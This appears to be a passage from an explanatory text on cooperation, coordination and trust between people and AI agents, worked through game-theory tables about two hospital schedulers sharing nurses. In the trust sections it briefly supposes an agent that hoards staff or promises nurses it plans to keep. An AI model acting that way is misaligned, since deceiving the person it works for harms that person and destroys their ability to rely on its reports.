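Nandi and Eliott propose a diagnostic framework called the Misalignment Mosaic, which has four parts. "Terminological inconsistency" occurs when researchers use the same word for different designs. "Interpretive ambiguity" occurs when observers read the same behaviour differently. "Concept-to-code decay" is the loss of an idea during programming, for example when a designer plans for robots that help each other but the finished robots only avoid collisions. "Morality as cooperation" concerns whether people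 are giving a technical result a moral meaning it doesn't have. Nandi and Eliott are also developing a reflection sheet for designers, possibly with one page for each part.

These tools could help a design team notice that its members mean different things by "cooperative", but the team would still have to choose which meaning to use. Nandi and Eliott say that they are not trying to craft definitions, and they leave several central questions open, including whether cooperation requires coordination and what makes an agent non-cooperative.

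Payoffs are enough to classify some of the paper's examples as cooperation or coordination. The first example is a person who helps a stranger carry a heavy box and then goes home to do a jigsaw puzzle with a partner. The helper gives up time and effort for the stranger's benefit, which is cooperation in Yamagishi's sense. If both people doing the puzzle just want to finish it, they only have to coordinate.

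Robots harvesting a field are another example. Whether they are cooperating or only coordinating depends on how their designers reward them. Nandi and Eliott suggest that the robots may only be coordinating if they follow fixed paths to avoid overlap and don't adapt to one another, but adaptation is a poor test. Robots that are all rewarded for the total harvest have nothing to gain at each other's expense, however cleverly they adapt. But if each is rewarded for its own harvest, a robot that could take crops from its neighbour's row gives something up by staying out of it, even if it never changes course. Watching the robots work may not reveal which reward they have.

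Their example of self-driving cars at a four-way stop is harder. Suppose two cars arrive together. The car that goes first gets 3 and the one that goes second gets 2. If both wait, each gets 1, and if both go, they crash and get 0. Neither choice is dominant, because each car should go if the other waits and wait if the other goes. As in the handover table, there are two equilibria, but here each car does better in the one where it goes first. A traffic rule can settle who goes first, and neither car then gains by breaking it, because the car that has to wait gets 2 by waiting and 0 by going. The cars' interests still agree only in part, even though the rule makes the problem look like coordination. Both do better without a crash, but each gets more by going first.

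## Shared goals and how goals depend on one another

Two schedulers who only have to coordinate may have to cooperate if their goals change, even when their available choices stay the same. Chiou defines a goal as a mental representation of a situation that someone wants to reach, a definition adapted from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (1998). People use goals to look for and choose actions, to check those actions as they carry them out, and to judge afterwards whether they succeeded. For example, a person who wants the waiting room empty by 5 o'clock looks for a room to open, tracks how many patients are left, and can tell at 5 whether the plan worked.

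A scheduling program can also compare the number of waiting patients with a target, but it is harder to say whether this gives the program a goal of its own.

A hospital's temptation to defect depends on whether it wants to reach a target or treat as many patients as possible. Suppose each hospital only wants to treat at least 5 patients. In the nurse-sharing table, a hospital reaches that target whenever its partner shares, whether or not it shares too, so it has no reason to keep its own nurse. If the target is 6, a hospital can reach it only by keeping its nurse while its partner shares, which leaves the partner with no patients treated. A hospital is therefore tempted to defect only if treating a sixth patient matters to it.

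### Three meanings of "a shared goal"

People say that two parties share a goal when each has the same target for itself. For example, both schedulers want to treat as many patients as possible at their own hospital. Sharing a goal in this sense can cause conflict. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Conflict*, the social psychologist Morton Deutsch describes two boys who each want to be the first to water a garden with the only hose. They pull at it and start punching each other, and neither gets to water the flowers.

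"Shared goal" can also mean a joint result that both parties want, such as the total number of patients treated at the two hospitals. Muzafer Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* (1958) describes a stricter kind, the superordinate goal, which appeals strongly to groups in conflict but can't be reached with their separate resources. Treating 10 patients in total is such a goal for the two hospitals if both want it, because they can reach it only if both share.

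Finally, one party may take on a goal because its partner has it. In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, Castelfranchi calls this goal adoption and treats it as a basic ingredient of both exchange and cooperation. Adoption therefore need not be altruistic. A scheduler may help clear the neighbour's waiting room for the sake of those patients, or to get a nurse in return next week.

These meanings are easy to tell apart if the partner drops its goal. Suppose the neighbouring hospital's patients all go home, and its scheduler withdraws its request for a nurse. A scheduler that had adopted the neighbour's goal would have nothing left to do for the neighbour. One whose goal was to increase the total number of patients treated would look for other patients to treat at either hospital. One whose only goal was to fill its own rooms would carry on as before.

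Chiou lists several pairs of terms for the difference between what one party wants and what a group wants. Woods, who studies how systems cope with surprises, writes of local and global goals, and the psychologist Clark writes of private and public ones. Chiou treats the pairs as related but notes that they have separate histories, and in ordinary use they don't mean the same thing. "Local" and "global" concern whose results the goal covers, while "private" and "public" suggest a difference in who knows about it. A scheduler may announce that its own patients come first, which makes its goal local but public. Another may aim to help both hospitals without saying so, which makes its goal global but private, and its neighbour may treat it as a rival as a result.

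### Goals that help or hinder each other

Deutsch worked out a general theory of such relations in his doctoral dissertation, which he published in 1949. In *A Personal Perspective on the Development of Social Psychology*, Deutsch (1999) recalls that he began by wondering how the nations on the new United Nations Security Council would deal with each other after Hiroshima. He then looked for a theory that would apply to individuals and groups as well as nations.

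The theory is based on how one party's success affects the other's. Goal interdependence is positive if a party is more likely to reach its goal when its partner reaches its own, and negative if the party is less likely to. The two schedulers who want to swap nurses at the same hour have positively linked goals. If a health authority gave a prize to whichever hospital treated more patients, their goals would be negatively linked, because only one could win.

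Deutsch expected these links to change how people behave. *Ten Major Scientific Contributions*, a summary of his work, reports that competitive tasks and rewards led to poor communication, suspicion, threats and deception, while cooperative ones led to helpfulness, openness and friendlier attitudes. Deutsch also cites hundreds of later studies of cooperative learning in schools, which he describes as consistent with his theory. Pupils in these studies helped each other more and usually learned more. This is good support for the theory among people, though Deutsch is summarising the evidence for his own idea. When a person works with a scheduling program, competitive rewards might make the person suspicious, but they won't have that effect on the program.

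The definition also suggests measuring how far two parties' interests agree by correlating their payoffs across the four cells of a table. In the handover table, each cell gives both parties the same payoff, so the correlation is +1. In the nurse-sharing table, it is about −0.71.

That correlation is strongly negative, even though both parties would gain by sharing. It comes from the two cells with a one-sided loan, where one party does very well and the other very badly. Between the two remaining cells, the schedulers' interests agree completely, since both prefer 5 to 3. A correlation also treats all four cells as equally likely, which they may not be.

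### Three kinds of control over a result

Interdependence theory, developed by Harold Kelley and John Thibaut, explains where these correlations come from. Thibaut had been a fellow student of Deutsch at the research centre Kurt Lewin founded at MIT. Like the formula for the first payoff table, the theory divides control over a party's result into the party's own control (O), its partner's control (P) and their joint control (J).

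Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, measure each kind of control as a difference between two averages. For a scheduler in the nurse-sharing table, the steps are:

- **Own control.** Sharing brings it 5 or 0, an average of 2.5, and keeping brings it 6 or 3, an average of 4.5. Sharing therefore changes its average result by −2.
- **Partner control.** If the partner shares, it gets 5 or 6, an average of 5.5. If the partner keeps, it gets 0 or 3, an average of 1.5. The partner's sharing is worth +4.
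- **Joint control.** If both make the same choice, it gets 5 or 3, an average of 4. If they choose differently, it gets 0 or 6, an average of 3. The difference is +1.

These figures are twice O, P and J because Razin and Feigh compare one choice directly with the other, while O, P and J measure the distance from the overall average. The next table gives the same figures for the three situations so far. The positive direction is opening the room, picking 2 o'clock or sharing the nurse.

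| Situation | Own control | Partner control | Joint control | Correlation of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra rooms, no loans | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Handover | 0 | 0 | 5 | +1 |
| Nurse sharing | −2 | 4 | 1 | −0.71 |

In a table that looks the same from both sides, as these do, the correlation follows from the three kinds of control:

correlation = (2 × own × partner + joint²) / (own² + partner² + joint²)

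For the nurses this is (−16 + 1) / (4 + 16 + 1), or −15/21. The −16 is negative because own and partner control have opposite signs, so the same act moves the two results in opposite directions. In the handover table neither party can do that, because the results depend only on the combination of choices.

Razin and Feigh apply the method to a driver who decides whether to let an autonomous car drive, using invented payoffs that include feelings as well as costs. If the car drives, the driver gets 50 when it works well and −100 when it fails. Driving by hand and crashing when the car would have managed gives −50 because the driver feels regret. Driving by hand and then hearing that the car doesn't work gives 30 because the driver feels satisfied. These payoffs give −15 for own control, 35 for partner control and 115 for joint control, so the right choice depends mostly on whether the car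 works.

We can't tell from those three figures whether the car, or the company that built it, has anything to gain from failing. The driver's half of the table would be the same whether the car was simply faulty or its maker had saved money by cutting corners. To find a conflict of goals, we also need the other party's payoffs.

### Counting the partner's patients

So far each scheduler has cared only about its own hospital. Interdependence theory also allows for people who look beyond their own results in the table. According to Razin and Feigh, Thibaut and Kelley thought that people transform a situation in their minds, for instance by seeking the best joint result or trying to keep the two results equal. The theory also counts less concrete outcomes, such as the pleasure of meeting someone else's needs.

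We can transform the nurse-sharing table by having each party add its partner's patients, multiplied by an alignment weight a, to its own. If a is 0, each party counts only its own patients, and if a is 1, it counts both equally and tries to raise the total. The algebra that follows uses invented numbers and is not a published result.

If both share, each party treats 5 patients, so the outcome is worth 5 + 5a to each. If one party keeps while its partner shares, it treats 6 and its partner treats none, which is worth 6 to the party that keeps and 6a to the one that shares. If both keep, the outcome is worth 3 + 3a to each. The following table shows these values for the person, and the agent's table is the same with the roles reversed.

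| Value to the person | Agent shares | Agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Person shares** | 5 + 5a | 6a |
| **Person keeps** | 6 | 3 + 3a |

If the agent shares, the person does better by sharing too when 5 + 5a is more than 6, which is true when a is above 0.2. If the agent keeps, sharing is better for the person only when 6a is more than 3 + 3a, which requires a to be above 1. So a person who counts the neighbour's patients for even slightly less than their own should still keep the nurse if the agent keeps.

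Below a = 0.2, then, keeping is dominant. Both parties would still prefer sharing together to keeping together, because 5 + 5a is always more than 3 + 3a here, so the table remains a prisoner's dilemma. A little concern for the neighbour changes nothing. (At exactly 0.2 a party whose partner shares is indifferent.)

Between 0.2 and 1 there are two equilibria: both players share (cooperate), or both keep (defect). In either case, neither player gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone.

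At a = 1 each party counts only the total, which is 10 if both share and 6 otherwise. Both keeping is still an equilibrium, but a weak one, because a party whose partner keeps gets 6 whether it shares or keeps.

| What happens | Value at a = 0 | Value at a = 0.5 | Value at a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| It keeps, partner shares | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both keep | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| It shares, partner keeps | 0 | 3 | 6 |

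In the middle column, where a = 0.5, a scheduler no longer gains by exploiting a partner that shares, since its payoff would fall from 7.5 to 6. But if it shares and the partner keeps, it gets 3 instead of the 4.5 it would have got by keeping. Two schedulers that care about each other's patients can therefore still both keep their nurses, and treat 6 patients in total, because each expects the other to keep. To share, a scheduler must trust its partner enough to risk the lower payoff.

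Concern on one side isn't enough either. If the agent has a = 0.9 and the person has a = 0, keeping is the person's dominant strategy, and the agent's best response is to keep as well. A designer may therefore give a program considerate goals and still see it behave exactly like a selfish one, because the person it works with is selfish.

Each threshold is the ratio of what a party loses by sharing to what its partner gains. When the partner also shares, the party loses 1 patient and the partner gains 5, so the threshold is 1/5. When the partner keeps, the party loses 3 and the partner gains 3, so the threshold is 3/3. The range between the thresholds is wide because a loan does much more good when the other nurse is there too.

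Some prisoner's dilemmas have no such range. In the game that Yamagishi and colleagues used, cooperating always takes 1 from the player and gives the partner 2, so both thresholds are 1/2. Defecting is dominant below that weight and cooperating is dominant above it, with no stag hunt in between. Yamagishi's game has no joint control, and the nurse table has a little. The risk that remains under partial alignment comes from joint control, so a designer can't tell whether that risk is present without looking at the payoffs.

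### Can we add one party's payoff to another's?

The alignment weight requires both parties' payoffs to be in a common unit. Patients treated at two hospitals are roughly comparable, but payoffs often aren't. Razin and Feigh point out that multiplying all of one party's payoffs by 1,000 leaves its choices unchanged, so game theorists are wary of comparing payoffs between parties. This rescaling also leaves a correlation unchanged, but it changes the thresholds for *a*.

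An example in a textbook by Bartos and Wehr shows how much the result can depend on the scale of each person's points. A husband wants no children and his wife wants four. Suppose a questionnaire shows that four children are worth −3 points to him and 10 to her, while no children are worth 4 to him and −8 to her. If each gave the other's points full weight, both would prefer four children, by 7 points to −4. But if we triple the husband's points, the totals become 1 for four children and 4 for none, so both would prefer none, even though his own preference hasn't changed. In practice, this would reward whoever reports bigger numbers.

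The same problem arises when a programmer rewards a scheduler with points and has it add the person's satisfaction score. The score may have a weight of 0.5, but that weight doesn't measure how much the scheduler will give up for the person.

Some people also care more about equality than about totals. A scheduler whose only goal was for the two hospitals to treat equal numbers of patients would value 3 each as much as 5 each. It would aim to match its partner's choice, so two such schedulers would have a coordination problem, which they might well solve by both keeping.

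### Chicken and the battle of the sexes

Interests can also be partly opposed in other ways. Suppose the two hospitals share an admissions desk, and each scheduler decides whether to send someone to staff it. If both do, each hospital treats 5 patients. If only one does, that scheduler's hospital treats 3 and the other treats 6. If neither does, nobody is admitted and both hospitals treat 0.

| | Agent staffs the desk | Agent does not |
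|---|---|---|
| **Person staffs the desk** | 5, 5 | 3, 6 |
| **Person does not** | 6, 3 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of chicken with the same four payoffs as the nurse-sharing table, but the worst result now comes when both parties defect. Each party wants to leave the desk to the other but would rather staff it than have nobody there. In each of the two equilibria, one party does the work. The correlation is about +0.57, so the parties agree much more than in the nurse-sharing table, mainly because both want to avoid an empty desk.

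Alignment also works better here. If the partner staffs the desk, staffing it too is worth 5 + 5a, compared with 6 + 3a for staying away. Once a is above 0.5, staffing the desk is best whatever the partner does, so neither party has to guess what the other will do.

In a battle of the sexes, both parties want to match but prefer different ways of doing so, like the couple the game is named after, who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. For the hospitals, a handover at 2 o'clock might bring the person's hospital 5 extra patients and the agent's 3, while a handover at 3 o'clock would bring them 3 and 5. If the times don't match, neither hospital gets any extra patients. The self-driving cars at the four-way stop have a similar problem. With an alignment weight a, the person's preference for 2 o'clock shrinks from 2 patients to 2(1 − a). It disappears only at a = 1,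 and even then the schedulers have to agree on a time.

### How goals come to conflict at work

Two schedulers' goals often become opposed because resources are scarce, and rarely because someone meant them to be. On a quiet afternoon, a hospital may have an idle nurse it can lend without treating fewer patients. An hour later, when the beds are full, the schedulers' goals are the same, but each nurse the hospital lends reduces the number of patients it can treat.

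Chiou describes research by Stephens and colleagues (2011) on how emergency departments deal with other parts of a hospital. They studied how units keep enough in reserve to cope with surprises, and found three kinds of strategy. A unit acts defensively if it protects its own reserve by restricting another unit's, for example by borrowing staff ahead of an expected rush without asking who else needs them. It acts autonomously if it withdraws and looks after itself. Units act cooperatively if they create a common pool that both can draw on.

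A unit may have an innocent reason to withdraw. Chiou counts among the drawbacks of sharing the time and attention it takes to find out what the other unit needs, compare that with one's own needs and choose what to do. A payoff table that lists only nurses and patients omits them. A busy person may refuse a loan that would do the hospital no harm, because working that out would take too long.

Performance measures, which managers choose, are another source of conflict. The National Academies chapter suggests using interdependent measures, which make one unit's score depend partly on another's, to encourage cooperation within and between organisations. Suppose a scheduler earns a bonus of £10 for each patient at its own hospital and nothing for the neighbour's. Based on the bonus alone, a is 0. Adding £2 for each of the neighbour's patients raises a to 0.2, the lowest value at which the scheduler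 no longer gains by keeping the nurse.

A league table can do the opposite. If a hospital's ranking depends only on how many more patients it treats than its neighbour, each patient the neighbour treats counts against it, and a is −1. Each party then gets 0 whether both share or both keep. They lack even the common interest they would have in a prisoner's dilemma, and the correlation between their results is −1. The scoring method alone creates Deutsch's negative goal interdependence here.

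The third source is a difference in information. The National Academies committee warns that when an AI system acts on more information than people have, its goals may seem to conflict with theirs, and they may distrust it even though it performs well. For example, the scheduler might receive data from every ambulance in the region and hold a nurse back for a crash victim who is twenty minutes away. The person, who can't see that data, would see a patient waiting in the corridor and an agent that won't release a nurse. The warning is the committee's judgement, not an experimental result, but it is plausible.

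## When trust becomes necessary

A person who can't see the ambulance data still has to decide whether to trust an agent that refuses to release a nurse. The person should accept the refusal if the agent is holding the nurse for a crash victim, but should probably stop lending to the agent if it is hoarding staff.

Lee and See, whose review gave the examples of the airliner and the cruise ship, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine.

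The definition mentions goals because trust matters only if the person needs the agent for something. In the table where each hospital opens its own extra room and nobody lends nurses, the person's result doesn't depend on the agent, so the person doesn't need to trust it. Trust can also be limited to one goal. A person may trust the scheduler to keep to a handover time but not to lend a nurse during a busy hour.

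Uncertainty means the person can't be sure what the agent will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, someone who could guarantee another's action would not need to trust them.

Vulnerability means that the person has something to lose. In the nurse-sharing table, if one hospital shares its nurses and the other does not, the first treats nobody. It could have treated 3 patients by keeping its nurses too. A person with an idle nurse, however, could lend her without trusting the agent.

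### Trust and reliance

Researchers have defined trust as a belief, an attitude, an intention and a behaviour. Lee and See distinguish these using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour.

People can therefore trust a machine without relying on it. An operator may have no time to switch the automation on, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a machine they don't trust, as a scheduler might on a night when nobody else is available to assign the rooms. Counting how often people lend nurses measures their behaviour, so an experimenter needs other evidence to find out whether they trust the agent.

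Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. The same automatic controller always took over, but some participants believed it was another operator. Trust was more closely related to the decision to hand over control when people knew their partner was a machine. When they believed their partner was human, they were also more likely to hand over control if they thought others saw them as untrustworthy. One possible explanation is that people feel responsible for the result when they work with a machine but share the responsibility with a human colleague.

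### Trust in competence and trust in intentions

In another widely used definition, from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions because one expects them to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. The paper also gives three reasons for trusting someone: ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See match these with three kinds of information about automation.

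| Reason to trust a person | Counterpart in automation | Example for the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: having the necessary skills | Performance: what the automation does and how reliably | Its nurse usually arrives on time |
| Integrity: keeping to acceptable principles | Process: how the automation works, and whether this suits the situation | It decides on loans by a rule that the person understands and accepts |
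| Benevolence: meaning well by the other party | Purpose: why the designers built it | Its designers built it to help both hospitals |

Ability concerns an agent's competence, while benevolence concerns its intentions. Suppose the agent promises ten times to send a nurse, and five times no nurse arrives. The agent may be bad at arranging transport, or it may be promising nurses it plans to keep for itself. Its record is the same in both cases, but better transport would help only if transport is the problem.

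Competence can matter a great deal even if nobody gains from a failure. In Razin and Feigh's example of a driver and an autonomous car, the car's maker loses money and reputation if the car fails. But with the payoffs they invented for the driver, letting the car drive is the better choice only if its chance of working is at least about 0.57.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers mostly agree that trusting people means being vulnerable to betrayal and optimistic about their competence. They disagree about whether it also requires expecting them to act from a certain kind of motive. Lee and See's definition leaves this open, since an agent can help someone reach a goal for different reasons.

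Motives are a particular difficulty with automation. Lee and See say that it has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, so a person can still have reasons to trust or distrust its purpose. Rempel and colleagues (1985) describe trust in close relationships as beginning with predictability and only later becoming faith in the other person. Muir and Moray (1996) found nearly the reverse with automation. Their operators had read what the automation was for, and their trust in its purpose was high from the start, before they had much experience of its performance.

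### Wagner and Arkin's conditions

Wagner and Arkin (2011) wanted a robot to be able to tell from a payoff table whether a choice requires trust. They call the party that takes the risk the trustor and the other the trustee. Their running example is the trust fall, in which one person leans back and relies on another to catch them. Leaning back is worth 6 to the trustor if the trustee catches them and −6 if not, and staying upright is worth 0 either way.

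Wagner and Arkin derive five conditions from Lee and See's definition:

1. The trustee does not act before the trustor.
2. If the trustor chooses the trusting action, the trustor's result depends on what the trustee does. The difference must be larger than a set threshold.
3. If the trustor chooses the untrusting action, the result does not depend on the trustee, or depends on it by less than a second threshold.
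4. The trustor does best if it trusts and the trustee fulfils that trust, worse if it doesn't trust, and worst if it trusts and the trustee breaks that trust.
5. The trustor believes that the trustee is sufficiently likely to fulfil the trust.

A program can check the first four from the payoffs and the order of play, but the fifth depends on what the trustor knows about the trustee.

The handover table fails this test. If the agent has announced 2 o'clock, trusting it means picking 2 o'clock, which brings the person's hospital 5 extra patients if the agent follows through and 0 if it doesn't. But picking 3 o'clock is just as risky, because it brings 0 extra patients if the agent follows through and 5 if it doesn't. The person has no safe choice, and can do as well by correctly distrusting the agent as by correctly trusting it. Wagner and Arkin suggest calling situations in which every available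 action carries such a risk "forced trust".

The result would change if the person had a safe choice, such as cancelling the swap and treating 2 extra patients whatever the agent does. Going ahead at 2 o'clock would then mean treating 5 extra patients if the agent turns up and none if it doesn't, compared with a certain 2. The situation requires trust as long as the threshold in the second condition is below 5, and the person should go ahead if the chance that the agent turns up is more than 0.4. Pure coordination can therefore require trust, but only in the agent's competence.

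In the nurse-sharing table, the person gets 5 or 0 by sharing and 6 or 3 by keeping. Whether keeping counts as safe depends on the threshold. But the fourth condition fails at any threshold, because when the agent shares, the person does better by keeping (6) than by sharing (5).

Wagner and Arkin tested a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 12, 8, 4 and 0, with both thresholds arbitrarily set at 6, and found that it didn't demand trust. Yet they call the prisoner's dilemma a borderline case, and say it would demand trust if one of the trustor's payoffs rose from 8 to 9 and the thresholds changed to 8 and 9. The changed game would still fail their own fourth condition, because 9 is less than 12. No prisoner's dilemma can meet that condition, because the temptation always exceeds the reward.

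The stag hunt does pass. Wagner and Arkin's version, which they call the Trust Situation, gives the trustor a payoff of 12 if both parties trust and 0 if only the trustor does. A trustor who doesn't trust gets 8 or 4, depending on what the trustee does.

Chicken also meets the conditions. In the hospitals' version, a person who leaves the shared admissions desk to the agent gets 6 if the agent staffs it and 0 if nobody does. A person who staffs the desk gets 5 if the agent does too and 3 if it doesn't. The trusting action is therefore to stay away and rely on the agent to do the work. Most people would hardly call that a trusting way to treat a colleague, but it qualifies because the conditions don't include the trustee's payoff.

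Wagner and Robinette (2015), in *Towards Robots that Trust*, tested whether the conditions matched people's judgements of trust. Each of 128 participants read twelve short stories in which one character had to decide whether to do something with a partner. In a typical story that met the conditions, acting with the partner brought $2,000 if the partner did well and nothing if the partner did badly, while not acting brought $400. The participants then said whether the character's decision showed trust.

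Their answers agreed with the conditions 92.8 per cent of the time when the story met them and 66.4 per cent of the time when it did not. The correlation over all 1,536 answers was 0.592. A second experiment, in which people could follow a robot through a simulated maze, gave a correlation of 0.406.

Agreement was lowest, at 35.9 per cent, for stories in which the result depended entirely on the partner and was better if the partner did well. Most participants thought that these stories involved trust, even though the character's own decision made no difference. Several explained that the character was relying on the partner to perform well in any case. They seem to have thought of trust as an attitude, as Lee and See do, whereas the conditions concern whether a choice requires trust. None of the types of story was a prisoner's dilemma, so the experiment doesn't show how people would describe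 the loan of a nurse.

### Fear and temptation

Chiou uses the prisoner's dilemma to argue that cooperation requires trust, because both parties avoid the bad outcome only if each trusts the other not to defect. But if the schedulers meet only once and the person cares only about their own hospital, the person has a reason to keep their nurse even when they are certain that the agent will share its own. Their hospital then treats 6 patients if they keep the nurse and 5 if they share.

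Let p be the person's estimate of the probability that the agent shares. Sharing brings 5p patients on average and keeping brings 6p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 3p, so keeping is better by 3 − 2p. This advantage falls from 3 patients when the person is sure the agent will keep its nurse to 1 when the person is sure it will share. With more trust, the person expects to lose fewer patients by sharing, but sharing never becomes the better choice.

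A party in a prisoner's dilemma has two reasons to defect. One is the fear of being exploited, since here a party whose counterpart defects gets 3 patients by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The other is the temptation to exploit, since a party whose counterpart cooperates gets 6 patients by defecting and 5 by cooperating. Trust relieves only the fear. If anything, a selfish person who trusts the agent is more confident that defecting will succeed.

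Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, illustrates the difference with two men in a rowing boat. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles. This is a stag hunt, in which each man wants to row if the other does and holds back only if he doubts that the other will. If they sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, and have a hot dinner waiting across the lake, each will row whatever the other does. Without the dinner, this second arrangement becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each man would rather rest even if he knew the other was going to row.

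The next table gives the size of the two motives in three of the hospital situations. A negative number means that the motive favours cooperating.

| Situation | Temptation: gain from defecting if the partner cooperates | Fear: gain from defecting if the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse sharing, each counts only its own patients | 1 | 3 |
| Nurse sharing, each gives the partner's patients half weight | −1.5 | 1.5 |
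| Admissions desk (chicken) | 1 | −3 |

Trust can determine whether the person cooperates in the middle row, where the only reason left to defect is fear, not temptation. In chicken, trusting the agent to staff the desk gives the person a reason to defect, because they then do better by staying away.

Chiou's claim is more plausible for someone willing to give something up, and her definition of cooperation already assumes such a person. Suppose someone would accept treating up to 2 fewer patients for the sake of both hospitals. Sharing means treating 3 − 2p fewer patients, so this person will share only if p is at least 0.5, which makes trust necessary. A selfish person would not share even with trust, and someone willing to treat 3 fewer patients would share without it.

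### How much trust a partly aligned person needs

The alignment weight a quantifies this willingness as how much a party counts the partner's patients alongside its own. When a is between 0.2 and 1, the nurse-sharing table is a stag hunt, and the person's best choice depends on p.

We can weight the person's values for the four outcomes, worked out earlier, by the probabilities. The person then does at least as well by sharing when

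(5 + 5a)p + 6a(1 − p) ≥ 6p + (3 + 3a)(1 − p).

Collecting the terms in p gives

p ≥ 3(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

The numerator is the fear, and the denominator is the fear minus the temptation, both multiplied out for this table. The figures below are calculated from the invented payoffs and are not experimental findings.

| Alignment weight a | Lowest p at which sharing pays |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 |
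| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 |

If a person gives the neighbour's patients a weight below 0.2, the formula requires a trust level above 1, so no amount of trust is enough. A person who gives them half weight needs to think the agent is at least 50% likely to share. One who counts all patients equally doesn't need any trust, because 6patients are still treated in total if the loan isn't returned. Trust therefore matters only for weights above 0.2 and below 1, which is exactly the range where Wagner and Arkin's fourth condition holds.

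The formula uses the person's own weight, so making the agent more considerate does not change the person's threshold. It does give the person better grounds for a high estimate of p. Even then, an agent with a weight of 0.5 will share only if it expects the person to share.

Lee and See say that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Poor calibration is harmful here only if it puts the person's estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the person's weight is 0.5 and the agent actually shares nine times out of ten. A person who thinks it shares six times out of ten underestimates the agent badly but still shares. If the agent shares only four times out of ten, the same estimate leads to a mistake, because sharing is then worth 4.8 on average and keeping is worth 5.1.

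### Lending first

So far, the schedulers have decided at the same time. Now suppose the person decides first and the agent can see the decision. If the person keeps their nurse, the agent keeps its nurse too, and each hospital treats 3 patients. If the person shares, the agent can either share, so that each hospital treats 5, or keep its nurse, so that the person's hospital treats 0 and its own treats 6.

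This is a sequential trust game. Chiou takes a definition of trust from one such game, by Berg and colleagues (1995), in which the trustor first gives the trustee the right to make a decision, and the trustee then makes a decision that affects them both. Razin and Feigh list four requirements that game theorists commonly use for such games:

- The trustor does worse if the trustee betrays it than if it had not trusted. Here it treats 0 patients and could have treated 3.
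- The trustor does better if the trustee fulfils the trust than if it had not trusted (5 against 3).
- The trustee gains by betraying the trustor (6 against 5).
- The trustee does better by fulfilling the trust than if the trustor had not trusted it at all (5 against 3).

The loan now also satisfies all of Wagner and Arkin's payoff conditions, given suitable thresholds. Moving first removes the person's temptation, because they can no longer keep a nurse while the agent shares. Sharing brings 5p on average and keeping one always brings 3, so a person who cares only about their own hospital should share if p is above 0.6. When the two decided at the same time, no value of p was high enough to justify sharing.

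The agent, by contrast, knows what the person has done, so it faces no risk, but it can still treat a sixth patient by keeping its nurse. A person who reasons backwards from that choice will expect a self-interested agent to keep its nurse, and so won't lend their own. Game theorists call this result a subgame perfect equilibrium, an equilibrium that also holds at every later stage of the game.

People trust each other more often than this prediction allows. Razin and Feigh say it explains roughly 60 to 80 per cent of trustors' decisions. They mention several explanations for the rest, including concern for reputation, moral norms, guilt and a dislike of unequal results. They also point out that these games leave out the trustee's ability, which is central to most research on trust in robots. A trustee in the laboratory can always return the money, but an agent that intends to return a nurse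 may be unable to do so.

In the usual laboratory version, the investment game, an investor sends money to a trustee, the money triples, and the trustee decides how much to send back. An investor who sends $10 gets back $15 if the trustee returns half of the $30, and nothing if the trustee keeps it all. If those are the only two outcomes, the investor profits on average when the chance of an even split is above two thirds. Wagner and Arkin describe a study by King-Casas and colleagues in which pairs of people played ten rounds of this game. The best predictor of a change in trust was how much the partner had reciprocated before, with a correlation of 0.56 for investors and 0.31 for trustees.

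### When the schedulers meet again

Repetition gives a selfish party a reason to cooperate, because its partner can respond to a betrayal in the next round. Suppose again that the schedulers decide at the same time and that each counts only its own patients (a = 0). After every shift, they have a fixed chance d of facing the same choice again. One strategy is to share until the partner fails to share, and to keep from then on.

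If the agent follows this strategy, the person can treat one extra patient now by keeping, but will then treat 3 patients instead of 5 in each later shift. The expected number of later shifts is d/(1 − d), so the expected loss is 2d/(1 − d) patients. When d is at least 1/3, this loss is at least as large as the gain of one patient, so it is an equilibrium for both schedulers to share until betrayed.

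There must always be a chance of another round. If both schedulers know that the tenth shift is the last, keeping is dominant in that shift because nobody can punish it afterwards. A betrayal in the ninth shift then makes no difference to the tenth, so keeping is best in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier shift.

Sharing until betrayed is not the only equilibrium, because it is also an equilibrium for both to keep every time. With d at 1/2 the schedulers meet twice on average, and the person's expected totals are:

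| Total for the person | Agent shares until betrayed | Agent always keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Person shares until betrayed** | 10 | 3 |
| **Person always keeps** | 9 | 6 |

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Let p now be the person's estimate of the probability that the agent shares until betrayed, and suppose the agent otherwise always keeps. Sharing until betrayed has an expected payoff of 10p + 3(1 − p), and always keeping has one of 9p + 6(1 − p), so sharing is at least as good when p is 0.75 or more. For other values of d, the threshold is 3(1 − d)/2. It is 1 when d is 1/3 and 0.15 when d is 0.9, which means the schedulers can expect ten shifts together. A selfish person therefore needs less trust to share when the two expect to work together for longer. A higher alignment weight has a similar effect in a single meeting.

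Tit-for-tat is a simple form of reciprocity in which a scheduler shares on the first shift and then copies what its partner did on the previous shift. It is more forgiving than sharing until betrayed, because a partner that has defected can win back cooperation by sharing once. Against a partner that always keeps, or one that also plays tit-for-tat, both strategies bring the same totals, so the threshold at d = 1/2 is again 0.75.

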